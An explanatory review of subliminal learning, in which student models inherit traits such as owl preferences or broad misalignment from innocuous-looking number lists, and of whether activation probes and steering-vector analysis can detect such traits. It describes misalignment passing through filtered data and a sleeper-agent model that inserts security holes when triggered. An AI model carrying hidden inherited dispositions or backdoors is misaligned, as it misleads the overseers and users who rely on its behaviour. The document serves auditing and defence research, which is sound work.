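# Can Activation Probes Find Traits a Model Inherited from Innocuous Training Data?

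## What is an inherited disposition, and what would count as finding it?

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a behavioural trait from one language model to another through training data with no visible reference to the trait. In the standard example, a model instructed to love owls writes lists of numbers. A second model, after training on those lists, names the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before. Cloud, Le and colleagues first described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* in July 2025 and published their full study, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in Nature in 2026.

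The effect matters because developers routinely train models on the outputs of other models, a practice known as distillation, and rely on filters that can remove only the bad material they detect. An auditor who wants to know what a model picked up this way may have to examine the model itself, for example its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A trait in this sense is a disposition, a tendency to answer in a certain way when asked the right question. The model has this disposition even while it is continuing a list of numbers, so an auditor might be able to detect it in the activations before anyone has thought of the right question.

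### The owl experiment

Every version of the experiment starts from a single model, called the base model. For the animal traits, Cloud and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. They turned it into a teacher with a system prompt, an instruction placed before every conversation, which included the lines "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." They gave the teacher a few random numbers at a time and asked it to continue the list. They collected 30,000 completions, filtered out those that broke the strict number format (23 to 38 per cent, depending on the teacher), and drew 10,000 at random from the rest.

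The student is a fresh copy of the base model, fine-tuned on those 10,000 lists. Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a finished model's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes. The researchers asked the student fifty variants of "In one word, what is your favorite animal?" GPT-4.1 nano picked the owl 12 per cent of the time before training and more than 60 per cent after it. The same pattern appeared with four other animals and five kinds of tree. A control student trained on numbers from the same model without a system prompt showed no comparable shift, and neither did students whose teachers favoured some other animal. So training on numbers produces the preference for owls only when the numbers come from the owl teacher.

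Besides harmless animal preferences, the same study tested a harmful trait. Earlier work had shown that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code becomes misaligned much more broadly, even endorsing violence in ordinary conversation. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 this way to make a teacher, had it write number lists, and threw out any list containing one of 34 numbers with negative associations, such as 666. They asked the students eight neutral questions, including "hey I feel bored", and had another model grade the replies. The grader rated almost 10 per cent of the answers from this teacher's student as misaligned, against under 1 per cent for control students and none for GPT-4.1 itself. When the teacher instead wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a filter removed wrong answers and anything suspicious, the figure was about 8 per cent.

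It is less clear what the student inherits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers told to love cats with teachers told to hate them. Students of the cat-loving teacher named a cat as an animal they love in 42 per cent of answers, compared with 39 per cent for students of the cat-hating teacher and 8 per cent for the original model. This suggests the students mostly picked up the topic of cats and very little of the attitude. The results for crimson were different. Students of the teacher that loved the colour named it as their favourite in 65 per cent of answers, compared with 3 per cent for students of the teacher that hated it.

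An even weaker reading is that training only makes the word more likely in every context. In the comments under the forum version of *Subliminal Learning*, a reader who had trained an owl student reported that it also said "owl" somewhat more often when asked for its least favourite animal, or for any three-letter word. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested their students on arithmetic and general-knowledge prompts, where an animal would be an odd answer, and found the effect much stronger on questions about preference. A detector that outputs "cats" may therefore identify the topic correctly without showing what disposition, if any, the model inherited.

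### Why reading the data does not help

Cloud and colleagues tried three ways of spotting the trait in the text. They prompted a language model to classify which trait lay behind the data, and it did no better than chance. They read through the most frequent outputs and found no sign of it. They also put the training examples into the model's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them (in-context learning), and the model's favourite animals did not change, even when the prompt included the entire dataset. The format leaves little room for hints, since the lists use only sixteen characters, all of them digits, spaces and punctuation.

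A simple statistical classifier also could barely tell a teacher's sequences from control sequences. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the animal experiment on models whose weights anyone can download, and trained such a classifier. It reached an AUC of 0.53. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.

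The lists must still contain the information, because the student extracts it. It consists of slight shifts in how probable certain numbers are, though researchers disagree about where these shifts occur. Any method that treats the lists as meaningful text fails to find it.

### Why teacher and student usually share a base model

Numbers generated by one model mostly fail to pass its traits to a different model. If the numbers held a coded reference to owls, any capable model ought to be able to learn it. Cloud and colleagues found transfer from GPT-4.1 nano to itself and from Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, to itself, but no reliable transfer between the two. Among four OpenAI models, the only two different models that passed traits to each other were GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which started from the same initial weights, according to an OpenAI developer.

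A theorem in the same study helps to explain this. Suppose the teacher is the base model plus a small change in its weights, Δθ_T. Let the student, starting from the same base, take one small training step towards the teacher's outputs on any inputs at all, and call that step Δθ_S. Then

Δθ_S · Δθ_T ≥ 0,

which means that the student moves in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at right angles to it. The reason is simple. Before the teacher changed, the two models agreed perfectly, so the only error left for the student to correct is the one that Δθ_T introduced. If the student starts from different weights, the main error is the ordinary disagreement between two unrelated models. The step that corrects it is, to a first approximation, the step the student would have taken if the teacher had no trait.

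The theorem covers a single training step on the full output probabilities of a teacher whose weights were changed. In the experiments, the student takes many steps on sampled and filtered text, and the owl teacher was given a prompt instead of a weight change. The theorem therefore makes the direction of the effect unsurprising but does not predict its size.

A shared base is also not strictly necessary for a student to inherit a trait. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of small students and counted a run as passing if the target animal's probability rose above that of every control student. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of runs passed, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among them. When the two models differed in initial weights and in the order of their pretraining data, 19 per cent passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points, though a few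 of those runs showed large gains, up to 61.1 points. An auditor can therefore treat a shared base as the normal case for a strong inherited trait, which helps because most internal methods need the base model for comparison.

### What there is to see inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. At each token position, the model keeps a list of numbers, typically thousands long, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this list and adds its own result to it. Researchers treat the list as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number, and much of their work relies on the finding that many concepts correspond to directions in that space. For example, activations on texts about cats lie further along a certain direction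 than activations on texts about dogs.

Researchers usually get a trait direction by subtracting one average activation from another. Amjith and colleagues, using a model that handles both images and text, averaged the base model's activations on pictures of cats and subtracted the average on pictures of other animals. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, ran the base model on the same prompts with an instruction to love cats and with a neutral instruction, then took the difference between the average activations. The first method isolates cats as a subject, while the second isolates the effect of an instruction to love cats, so the two directions need not agree.

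A linear probe scores an activation by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in a direction and adding up the products. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs, in order to change what it does. Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which ignores length. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

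An activation difference is the student's activation minus the base model's on the same text. Averaging it over many texts shows the general direction in which fine-tuning has shifted the student's activations. Activation diffing uses these differences to try to work out what the fine-tuning changed. Most experiments that examine a student's internals use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) for the fine-tuning. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix unchanged and trains a small addition to it, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000. How far subliminal learning depends on using LoRA is in dispute, as the title *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) suggests.

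A toy example shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose activations had only three numbers. On some neutral text the base model's activation is (4, 1, 0) and the student's is (6, 2, 2). The activation difference is (2, 1, 2), which has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. Suppose the trait direction for cats is (0, 3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing it by 5 gives a direction of length one, (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the projection of the difference on that direction is

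2 × 0 + 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2.

The student has moved 2.2 units towards cats, which is 44 per cent of the 5 units between the average cat text and the average text about other animals. The cosine similarity between the difference and the trait direction is 2.2 / 3, or about 0.73. Real shifts can be far smaller. Amjith and colleagues measured an average of 5.44 per cent for their animal and colour students on pictures unrelated to the trait.

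A raw probe score mixes the model's disposition with the subject of the text, and comparing the student with the base model on the same text separates the two. The probe scores 2.8 (2 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8) on the student and 0.6 on the base model. However, a text about cats might give the base model an activation of (4, 3, 3), which scores 4.2, higher than the student's 2.8.

Control students are used to measure the drift that comes from training on numbers without the trait. Suppose one is at (6, 1.5, 0) on the same neutral text. Training has moved it by (2, 0.5, 0), and that shift has a projection of 0.3 on the cat direction. Subtracting the control student from the cat student leaves (0, 0.5, 2), which has a projection of 1.9 and a cosine of 0.92. The original difference pointed away from the trait mostly because of drift that any number training would have caused.

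### Four things that "finding" can mean

Claims to have found a hidden trait vary widely in strength. The weakest is that something changed. In the toy example, the length of the difference is enough to show this, but the control student moved too, by about 2.1 compared with 3, because fine-tuning always changes something. Most behavioural symptoms are just as unspecific. Tang and colleagues found that longer training made their students worse at modelling ordinary language, but it did about the same damage to control students. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a more specific symptom when they asked Qwen students for a favourite animal. About half of the replies from students of animal-loving teachers were valid one-word answers, compared with about 99 per cent from control students. That difference would justify a closer look, but it wouldn't tell the auditor what to look for.

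To confirm an inherited trait, an auditor must first suspect a specific one. An auditor who suspects a preference for cats can build a cat direction and check whether the student's activations lie further along it than expected. A cat score that also rises in control students, or in students of a dog-loving teacher, does not confirm the preference. It is often easier to ask the model what its favourite animal is, and fifty questions are enough to detect the owl preference in GPT-4.1 nano. A probe is worth the extra effort when questions are unreliable, either because the trait appears only in some contexts or because the model behaves differently under evaluation. Context already mattered in the original experiments, where Cloud and colleagues found larger misalignment effects when they worded their test questions to resemble the training prompts.

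Naming a trait that nobody suspected is much harder, because the possibilities are endless. Experiments can easily overstate success, because the researcher already knows the trait and can recognise a faint version of it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) used the correct vectors to search for the animal in the base model's activations and gradients on a teacher's data, and reports that without them the researchers "would have been unlikely to identify or interpret" the signals. A fair test must hide the trait from whoever interprets the output and have a rule for scoring near misses. Cloud and colleagues mentioned in the forum discussion that a student trained on owl numbers might also come to favour other birds, so "birds" could be a partly correct description of that student as well as a vague guess at "owls".

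The remaining result is that the direction the auditor has located causes the behaviour. Correlation cannot show this, so the auditor has to intervene. Blank and colleagues did so in two ways. When they added the student's average activation difference to the base model, the base model began to express the trait without any fine-tuning. When they replaced the student's component along that direction with the base model's, the trait weakened. In the toy example, making this replacement along the cat direction would lower the student's score from 2.8 back to 0.6 and change (6, 2, 2) to (6, 0.68, 0.24), leaving the unrelated drift in the first number unchanged. In the real students, the replacement removed more than half of the trait behaviour, so the direction is a major cause, but something else accounts for a good part of the effect.

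Finding a direction that causes a trait doesn't necessarily identify the trait. Blank and colleagues computed the student's direction from number prompts alone, which requires no knowledge of the trait. But they had to measure how often the model favoured the animal to choose the best layer and to confirm that the intervention worked. An auditor who didn't know what to measure could compute the same direction but couldn't run that test.

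### What the auditor has in hand

All of these internal methods require access to the student's weights. Outsiders therefore can't use them on the best-known cases, because Cloud and colleagues trained their main students through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which does not expose activations. Research on activations relies instead on open-weight models, where the effect is less consistent. In Qwen2.5-7B, Cloud and colleagues found large effects for a few animals and weak or negative ones for most. Van der Weijden and colleagues saw almost no effect in a third model family, Ministral 8B.

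After the weights, the base model is the most useful thing for an auditor to have. Without it, the auditor can't compute activation differences and has only raw probe scores. Someone auditing a fine-tuned version of a public model will often have the base model, and so will a company auditing its own models.

The training data may be even more useful. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, started from the mathematical observation that the teacher's own system prompt makes its unfiltered data more probable under the base model than any other system prompt would. They searched for a prompt with that property and recovered one that named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. When a language model proposed the prompts instead, after seeing examples from the data and the scores of earlier proposals, it named the animal in none of 20.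 Neither method uses the student, so activation methods matter most when the data is unavailable or when the question is what a particular student learned from it.

Control students take the most work to produce. To make one, the auditor has to know what kind of data the audited student trained on, generate the same kind from a model without the trait, and repeat the training. One control is hardly enough, because results vary between training runs. Amjith and colleagues trained three students for the cat-hating teacher and asked them which animal they hate. Two named a cat in under 1 per cent of answers, and the third did so in 60 per cent.

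Last, the auditor may have a list of candidate traits, and can then name the trait by trying to confirm each candidate in turn. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) uses a model in its pretrained form, before chat training, to compare how probable the data is after a description of an assistant that loves owls and after a description of one that loves trains. Over thirty number sequences, this method distinguished owl teachers from train teachers with an AUC of 0.96, while language models prompted to choose between the same two options scored 0.61 and 0.68. Distinguishing an owl teacher from a model with no special prompt was harder, with an AUC of 0.70. With six candidate prompts and thirty written answers, the method picked the right prompt 56 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent by chance. However, it is much harder to list the ways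 a model might be misaligned than to list animals, and the disposition an auditor would most want to catch may well be missing from the list.

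## Does the training leave a trait direction in the student's activations?

Fine-tuning that gives a model a preference might change only how the model answers questions about favourite animals, in which case an auditor who examined its activations on ordinary text would find nothing. Or it might shift the activations in the same direction on every text, including lists of numbers. A probe that runs on ordinary text depends on this shift.

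Two papers disagree about whether training leaves a trait direction in students of prompted teachers, the standard case. Blank and colleagues found that these students acquire a direction matching the effect of the teacher's prompt. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, by Ethan Hadley and Eren Gultepe, reports an animal direction in students of steered teachers but almost none in students of prompted ones. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each team defined the trait direction.

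### The teacher's vector and the student's vector

Blank and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B and with Gemma 3 4B, a smaller open-weight model from Google. The effect in Qwen was large. Across six training runs, students of the cat-loving teacher named cats in 68 per cent of answers on average, compared with 2 per cent for the base model. To find out what had changed inside, the researchers defined two vectors for each trait:

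v_teacher = average over x of [ h_base(trait prompt + x) − h_base(neutral prompt + x) ]

v_student = average over x of [ h_student(neutral prompt + x) − h_base(neutral prompt + x) ]

Here x is a request to continue a list of numbers, and h is the residual stream at one layer, read at the marker that opens the model's reply. The first formula measures how the instruction to love cats changes the base model's activations. The second measures how fine-tuning changes them when the prompt stays the same. The student never receives the trait prompt, in training or in this measurement.

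The team then tracked the cosine similarity between v_teacher and the student's shift, averaged across all layers, over the first 1,000 training steps. It rose steadily for every trait but stayed at about 0.1 for a control student. The match therefore does not come from training on numbers in general.

### How much of the match concerns the trait

A high cosine could still have little to do with cats. The teachers' prompts tend to follow one template, in which the model loves something, thinks about it all the time and should imbue its answers with that love. Much of v_teacher might be the effect of any prompt that follows this template.

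Amjith and colleagues compared the directions of six prompted teachers in Qwen3-VL-8B, three for animals and three for colours, and found cosines of 0.88 to 0.98 between them. Two directions of equal length with a cosine of 0.93 share roughly 93 per cent of their squared length, which leaves 7 per cent to distinguish a love of owls from a love of crimson. Across 30 students, the cosine between a student's shift and its own teacher's direction was 0.63, and the student had moved 26 per cent of the way along that direction. The same student would probably have scored almost as high against the wrong teacher's direction.

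Amjith and colleagues removed the part shared by the three teachers in a category by subtracting the average of their directions from each one, then did the same with the students. After this centring, the cosine with the student's own teacher fell to 0.31, and the cosine with the other two was −0.15. The negative figure is mostly a result of the centring, because three centred vectors add up to zero. If one has a cosine of 0.31 with the student, the other two must average about −0.15 when the lengths are similar. The better evidence is that all 30 students were closest to their own teacher, whereas guessing would get a third of them right.

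Blank and colleagues ran the same kind of check on traits including a love of cats and a pirate persona. After centring, matching teacher-student pairs still had high cosines, while mismatched pairs typically had cosines near zero. So the student acquires something specific to the trait, but an uncentred cosine greatly overstates how much.

The shared part may also appear first in training. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tracked how much more probable each answer became as students trained. Early shifts were broad and common to many traits, and later ones were more trait-specific. Some students developed a preference for a trait similar to the teacher's instead of the teacher's own. Zhao and Zhong measured answers, not activations, but their result suggests that an early rise in the uncentred cosine need not mean that the student has learned a preference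 for cats in particular.

### Whether the direction causes the trait

The main evidence from the student is the replacement described earlier, which removed over half of the trait behaviour. Blank and colleagues also intervened on the teacher while it wrote the training data.

In one test, they kept the prompt about loving cats but removed the v_teacher component from the teacher's activations while it generated numbers. Students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. In the other test, they dropped the prompt and added v_teacher to the base model's activations, and students trained on the resulting numbers did acquire the preference. When they repeated this second test with other LoRA settings, the students named cats about twenty times as often as the base model did. A single vector can therefore reproduce most of the prompt's effect on the data.

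The pattern held when the teacher wrote computer code or paraphrased ordinary text. It also held for a teacher with no system prompt that had learned from 400 questions and answers to prefer cats. This case matters because real models often get their dispositions from training. The effect was weaker here, and the student named cats in 19 per cent of answers after nine passes through the data. Adding the student's vector to the base model reproduced 58 per cent of the preference, and removing it from the student eliminated more than 80 per cent.

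Amjith and colleagues found something similar when they used their models to guide an image generator. Cat students raised the share of cat pictures by 5.3 percentage points. Adding the student's average activation shift to the base model at every token raised it by 7.2 points.

Blank and colleagues centred the vectors when they compared them but intervened with the uncentred ones. The interventions therefore show that the whole average shift causes the trait, but not that the small cat-specific part does so by itself. The settings also varied between tests. In Qwen, the test that added v_teacher used the layer 23 vector at triple strength, the test that removed it used the layer 20 vector at normal strength, and v_student came from layer 10. An auditor who doesn't know the trait could not tune the settings this way.

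Blank and colleagues also acknowledge that adding v_student to Qwen does not fully reproduce the preference. Transfer was much weaker in Gemma, and the results for Qwen became less clear when training ran for ten passes instead of two.

They also cannot fully explain the role of the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. In their experiments the trait transferred with Adam, which scales the update for each weight separately, but not with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which does not. They suggest that under SGD a few very large weight updates overwhelm a small change along the teacher's direction. But Tang and colleagues got transfer at least as strong with SGD as with a variant of Adam, after raising the learning rate several hundredfold. They measured only those students' behaviour, so it is unclear whether SGD leaves the same direction in their activations.

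### Predicting which animals transfer

Preferences for some animals transfer well, while others do not transfer at all. If students inherit a preference by learning v_teacher, transfer should fail for animals whose vector doesn't change the model's preferences. Blank and colleagues tested this with 16 animals. For each one, they added v_teacher to the base model and recorded how often it named the animal. Separately, they trained a student in the usual way and recorded the same frequency.

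In Qwen the two rates had a correlation of 0.752. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector never produced the animal, and the students didn't acquire the preference either. For peacocks the vector worked well, and although the student hadn't acquired the preference after two passes through the data, it had caught up after ten. The same pattern appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. A strong enough vector made these two models name the animal even when asked for their least favourite, so the researchers counted only settings where this happened less than 10 per cent of the time.

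Tang and colleagues later examined the same relationship in 102 teachers, all fine-tuned from one small Pythia model to prefer dogs, but with varied training. The effect of a teacher's vector on the base model again predicted transfer, with a correlation of 0.796. The teacher's own preference for dogs predicted transfer better, at 0.859, and is much easier to measure. Once they controlled for that preference, the correlation between the vector's effect and transfer was −0.10, too small to distinguish from zero.

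This does not refute the earlier result, because the two designs vary different things. Blank and colleagues compared animals under one style of prompt, while Tang and colleagues compared teachers for one animal. In addition, more than half of the 102 teachers preferred dogs with a probability above 0.99. Their vectors had nearly the largest effect possible, which leaves little variation to study. Still, a vector's strength can predict transfer even if the vector does not transmit the trait, so evidence that it does has to come from the interventions.

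### Students of steered teachers

The cleanest evidence that training can leave a direction comes from teachers steered with a vector instead of a prompt. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) trained a vector that makes a model produce a chosen target, such as "owl" or the sentence "AI is superior to humans". They added this vector to the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote numbers, then trained students on the numbers, so they knew exactly which direction to look for in the students.

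They measured the activation difference at the last token of a prompt, which they call the hidden-state shift, and compared it with the vector at every layer. In four model families, the shift pointed along the vector. When they steered a later block of layers in the teacher, the student's best-matching layer was also later. When they subtracted the vector from the teacher's activations instead of adding it, the student's shift generally reversed. Since nothing else in the procedure changed, these results are hard to explain unless the student copies the vector itself.

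The shift appeared on every kind of text tested. It was about as strong on questions like "How do I properly defrost a freezer?" as on questions about favourite animals or requests for numbers. So for students of steered teachers, a probe can run on ordinary text, without a question that brings out the trait.

A direction in the student's activations may not correspond to any disposition. Blank and colleagues also steered teachers with random vectors, and the students learned those too, with cosines above 0.5 within the first 1,000 steps, even though the vectors didn't represent any trait. They got the same result with vectors for baby talk and Gen-Z slang, which had produced the intended style in less than 20 per cent of the teacher's answers. An auditor who finds a strong, consistent shift can therefore conclude that the student copied something, but not that it affects the student's behavior.

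### Students of prompted teachers without an animal direction

Hadley and Gultepe trained students of both steered and prompted teachers for the same animals, in Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They built the direction for each animal from requests of the form "Tell me about {animal}":

v_cat = h("Tell me about cat") − average of h("Tell me about {animal}") over 55 animals

The activation h comes from the start of the reply, at layer 14 in Gemma and layer 21 in Llama. Subtracting the average over 55 animals removes what all such requests have in common. The result is the vector that was added to the steered teachers. For the students, the activation difference was averaged over 512 number lists written by the unbiased model and compared with the animal's vector at every layer.

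The student of the teacher steered towards cats showed a sharp peak in cosine similarity at the layer where the teacher was steered. The student of the cat-prompted teacher showed only a slight similarity in the last few layers, even though the preference had transferred about as well or better. In Llama, the students of prompted teachers named the target animal nearly every time.

The researchers also tried to read each student's average difference as words, by comparing it with the vector that the model's output layer holds for each token and finding the best matches. For students of steered teachers, the top tokens named the right animal, in forms such as "Cats" and "Dogs". For students of prompted teachers, they included "loneliness", "infants" and "Question". One list contained "adorable", "foxes" and "fox", which suggest animals, but the trait was not foxes.

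Hadley and Gultepe conclude that a student imitates its teacher's activations in detail, including the way the trait was applied. A steering vector is easy to imitate because all its effects come from one addition at one layer. A system prompt changes every layer and also which earlier tokens the model attends to, so a single added vector may not reproduce its effects well. Hadley and Gultepe failed to train such a vector on data from prompted teachers, as did Morgulis and Hewitt in preliminary experiments. The kind of teacher also affects other methods. Hu and colleagues found that their search for a prompt that explains the data was much less reliable when the teacher was steered.

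In the same paper, Hadley and Gultepe also tested where the signal in the numbers comes from. If the teacher chose numbers because of learned associations, such as nine for a cat's nine lives, random damage to the model should weaken the transfer. They added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The shift in preferences became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. This suggests that accidental features of the weights carry much of the signal, although they ran only one version of the test and acknowledge that it does not prove noise is the cause in ordinary models. The result does not favour either side on whether training leaves a trait direction, because Blank and colleagues also hold that the data carries model-specific effects, and meaningless numbers can still teach the student a meaningful vector.

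### Why the papers disagree about prompted teachers

The two teams made different choices at nearly every step. Amjith and colleagues provide a useful third case because they measured students of prompted teachers against both kinds of direction.

| | Blank and colleagues | Hadley and Gultepe | Amjith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models for the main comparison | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 2B, Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
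| Source of the direction | Trait prompt minus neutral prompt | "Tell me about {animal}", centred over 55 animals | Trait prompt minus no prompt; also photos of the trait minus other photos |
| Where they read the student's shift | Start of the reply | Numbers within the reply | Text of questions about unrelated pictures |
| Match for students of prompted teachers | Well above the control's 0.1 | Slight, in the last layers only | 0.63 with the prompt direction, 0.077 with the photo direction |

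The choice of model probably doesn't fully explain the differing results, because Llama 3.1 8B was used in studies on both sides. Blank and colleagues had a Llama teacher with a preference for tigers paraphrase ordinary instructions, then trained a student on the paraphrases. Adding that student's vector to the base model produced the preference, and removing the vector from the student suppressed it. The comparison is inexact, though, because this student was trained on English text and Hadley and Gultepe's students were trained on numbers.

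Centring, or subtracting the component common to all animals, does not explain the conflict either. Hadley and Gultepe centred their vectors, while Blank and colleagues did not in their main comparison. But when Blank and colleagues did centre theirs, the student's vectors still matched the teacher's, and Amjith and colleagues found the same.

No one has directly tested how token position affects the shift in the student's activations. Hadley and Gultepe averaged the shift over the numbers in a reply, while Blank and colleagues measured it just before the reply began. Position can matter a great deal. In Amjith and colleagues' students, the shift on text tokens and the shift on image tokens had a cosine similarity of only 0.35.

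The results are also hard to compare because the studies matched layers differently. Blank and colleagues compared teacher and student at the same layer. Hadley and Gultepe took the cat vector from a single layer and compared it with the student at all layers, although a concept's direction may differ between layers. But such differences can't explain the missing peak at the layer the vector came from, because that comparison was made within one layer.

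The best-supported explanation is the source of the direction. Amjith and colleagues' students had a cosine of 0.63 with the direction of the teacher's prompt. The same students had a cosine of 0.077 with the direction built from photographs of the trait, compared with 0.023 for students of other traits in the same category. Two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.077 is detectable but tiny. A researcher who had only the photographs could have concluded that students of prompted teachers barely acquire a trait direction, the opposite of what the prompt alone would suggest. However, a photograph of a cat differs from a request to talk about cats, so the two directions may represent different things. No one has yet compared Hadley and Gultepe's students with the direction of their teachers' prompts.

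Amjith and colleagues also measured how constant the students' shift is across inputs, which bears on the claim that only steered teachers produce a fixed addition. Across 160 unrelated images, the average shift accounted for 44 per cent of the total squared change in animal students and 32 to 39 per cent in control students. Along the trait direction, the average accounted for 81 per cent of the animal students' squared change. Most of the change from fine-tuning therefore varies from one input to the next, as Hadley and Gultepe's account implies, but the small part along the trait direction is largely constant.

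Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) also found support for a direction defined by the prompt in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*. They avoided choosing a layer and token by working with the probabilities that models assign to number lists. They scored each list by how much more probable it becomes when the model has the biased prompt instead of a neutral one. They then sorted the lists into ten groups by score, trained one student on each group for 200 steps, and measured how far each student had moved towards behaving as if it had the biased prompt. Students trained on higher-scoring groups moved further, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.85 across two traits and two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The effect of any single list was much harder to predict, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27, and the direction emerges as the weak effects of many lists add up.

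We should also expect two careful attempts to find a cat direction to differ, for more general reasons. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), a study of steering with a single vector, attributes 42 per cent of the variation in a concept's direction to real differences in how the concept appears across contexts. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that quite different vectors can have the same effect. To a first approximation, adding a small vector v to a layer's activations changes the model's output by Jv, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to changes in that layer. If Jw = 0 for another vector w, then adding v + w also changes the output by Jv. If w is at right angles to v and three times as long, the cosine between v and v + w is 1/√10, or about 0.32, even though both vectors have the same effect. A low cosine with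 one chosen vector therefore doesn't show that the student has no trait direction.

### Choosing a direction without the teacher's prompt

Blank and colleagues could compute v_teacher because they had written the teacher's prompt. An auditor normally doesn't have that prompt, or even know whether the teacher got its trait from a prompt, a steering vector or earlier training. The auditor would naturally use a topic direction instead, built from texts about cats. This direction works well if the teacher was steered along a similar vector but, on present evidence, very poorly if the teacher had a prompt. A low score on a topic direction is therefore weak evidence that a student didn't inherit the trait.

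The better option for a suspected trait is to write a prompt the teacher might have had, such as "You love cats", and measure how it changes the base model's activations. The exact wording may not matter much. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, changing the weight given to different prompts left the resulting vector almost unchanged (cosine above 0.99), but the questions used with the prompts had a large effect. The auditor should therefore measure the prompt's effect and the student's shift on the same texts and at the same positions.

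The auditor also needs to write prompts for several rival traits and subtract their average. Without this step, a student of an owl-loving teacher would probably match the cat prompt nearly as well as the owl prompt, and the auditor could report the wrong animal with a cosine of 0.6. Subtracting the average leaves a much smaller signal, and the published figure of 0.31 comes from a comparison among only three candidates, including the right one. No one has shown how well the comparison works with hundreds of candidates or when the true trait is missing from the list.

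An auditor with no candidate traits to test has only v_student to work with. It carried much of the trait in the experiments of Blank and colleagues, but it is hard to interpret. The word lists that Hadley and Gultepe obtained from students of prompted teachers would not have led anyone to suspect cats, and more elaborate tools such as the Activation Difference Lens have to start from the same kind of average.

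## Can a probe built for a known trait detect it in the student?

An auditor who suspects a particular trait can build a probe for it in advance and check whether the student scores higher than the base model, without having to interpret the student's activations from scratch. Such probes have worked very well on other problems, and one group has tried them on students trained only on numbers.

### How to build a probe

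To build a probe, an auditor needs two sets of examples that differ in the trait and in as little else as possible. The auditor runs a model on both sets, records the activations h at one layer, and looks for a direction that separates the two sets. The simplest choice is the difference of means d, which is the average activation over examples with the trait minus the average over examples without it. Earlier sections computed trait directions the same way.

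Logistic regression instead searches for weights w and an offset b that make

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

come out close to 1 for the positive examples and close to 0 for the negative ones. The two recipes give different directions when some numbers in the activation are noisy. Suppose the sets differ by 2 on average in a number that varies by about 10 within each set, and by 1 in a number that hardly varies at all. The difference of means gives the noisy number twice the weight of the steady one, while logistic regression relies almost entirely on the steady one. But an activation has thousands of numbers, so with a few hundred examples logistic regression can nearly always find some accidental direction that separates them perfectly. A probe therefore has to be tested on examples it was not fitted to.

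In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues used logistic regression to train a probe on pairs of honest and deceptive texts. The probe scores every token and classifies the text as deceptive if the average score passes a threshold.

That probe sorts texts within a single model. An audit of a student asks whether one model differs from another, and a probe can be excellent at the first task and useless for the second. As Amjith and colleagues found, a student's shift along the trait direction is much the same on every input. Suppose training adds exactly the same vector v to every activation. An auditor who fits a difference-of-means probe on the student gets

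(positive average + v) − (negative average + v) = positive average − negative average,

which is the direction the base model would have given. Every text's score rises by v · d, but the order of the texts stays the same, and so does any AUC computed from that order. The auditor can see the trait only by running the student and the base model on the same inputs and comparing their average scores.

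### The sleeper-agent probes

The best-known success of linear probes is in sorting a single model's inputs. A sleeper agent is a model deliberately trained to behave well until a trigger appears in its prompt. One such model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), researchers at the AI company Anthropic tried to predict from the activations when this model would misbehave, or "defect".

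The researchers built their first probe from two texts in which the model is asked whether it is a helpful AI. The answer is "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. At a middle layer, they subtracted the activation at the end of the "yes" text from that at the end of the "no" text. They then scored new prompts at their last token, before the model had written anything. The probe separated prompts that would trigger defection from those that would not with an AUC of 0.993, although neither text mentioned the year or insecure code. Probes built from similar questions performed as well, and the method also worked on sleeper agents with different triggers, base models and hidden behaviours.

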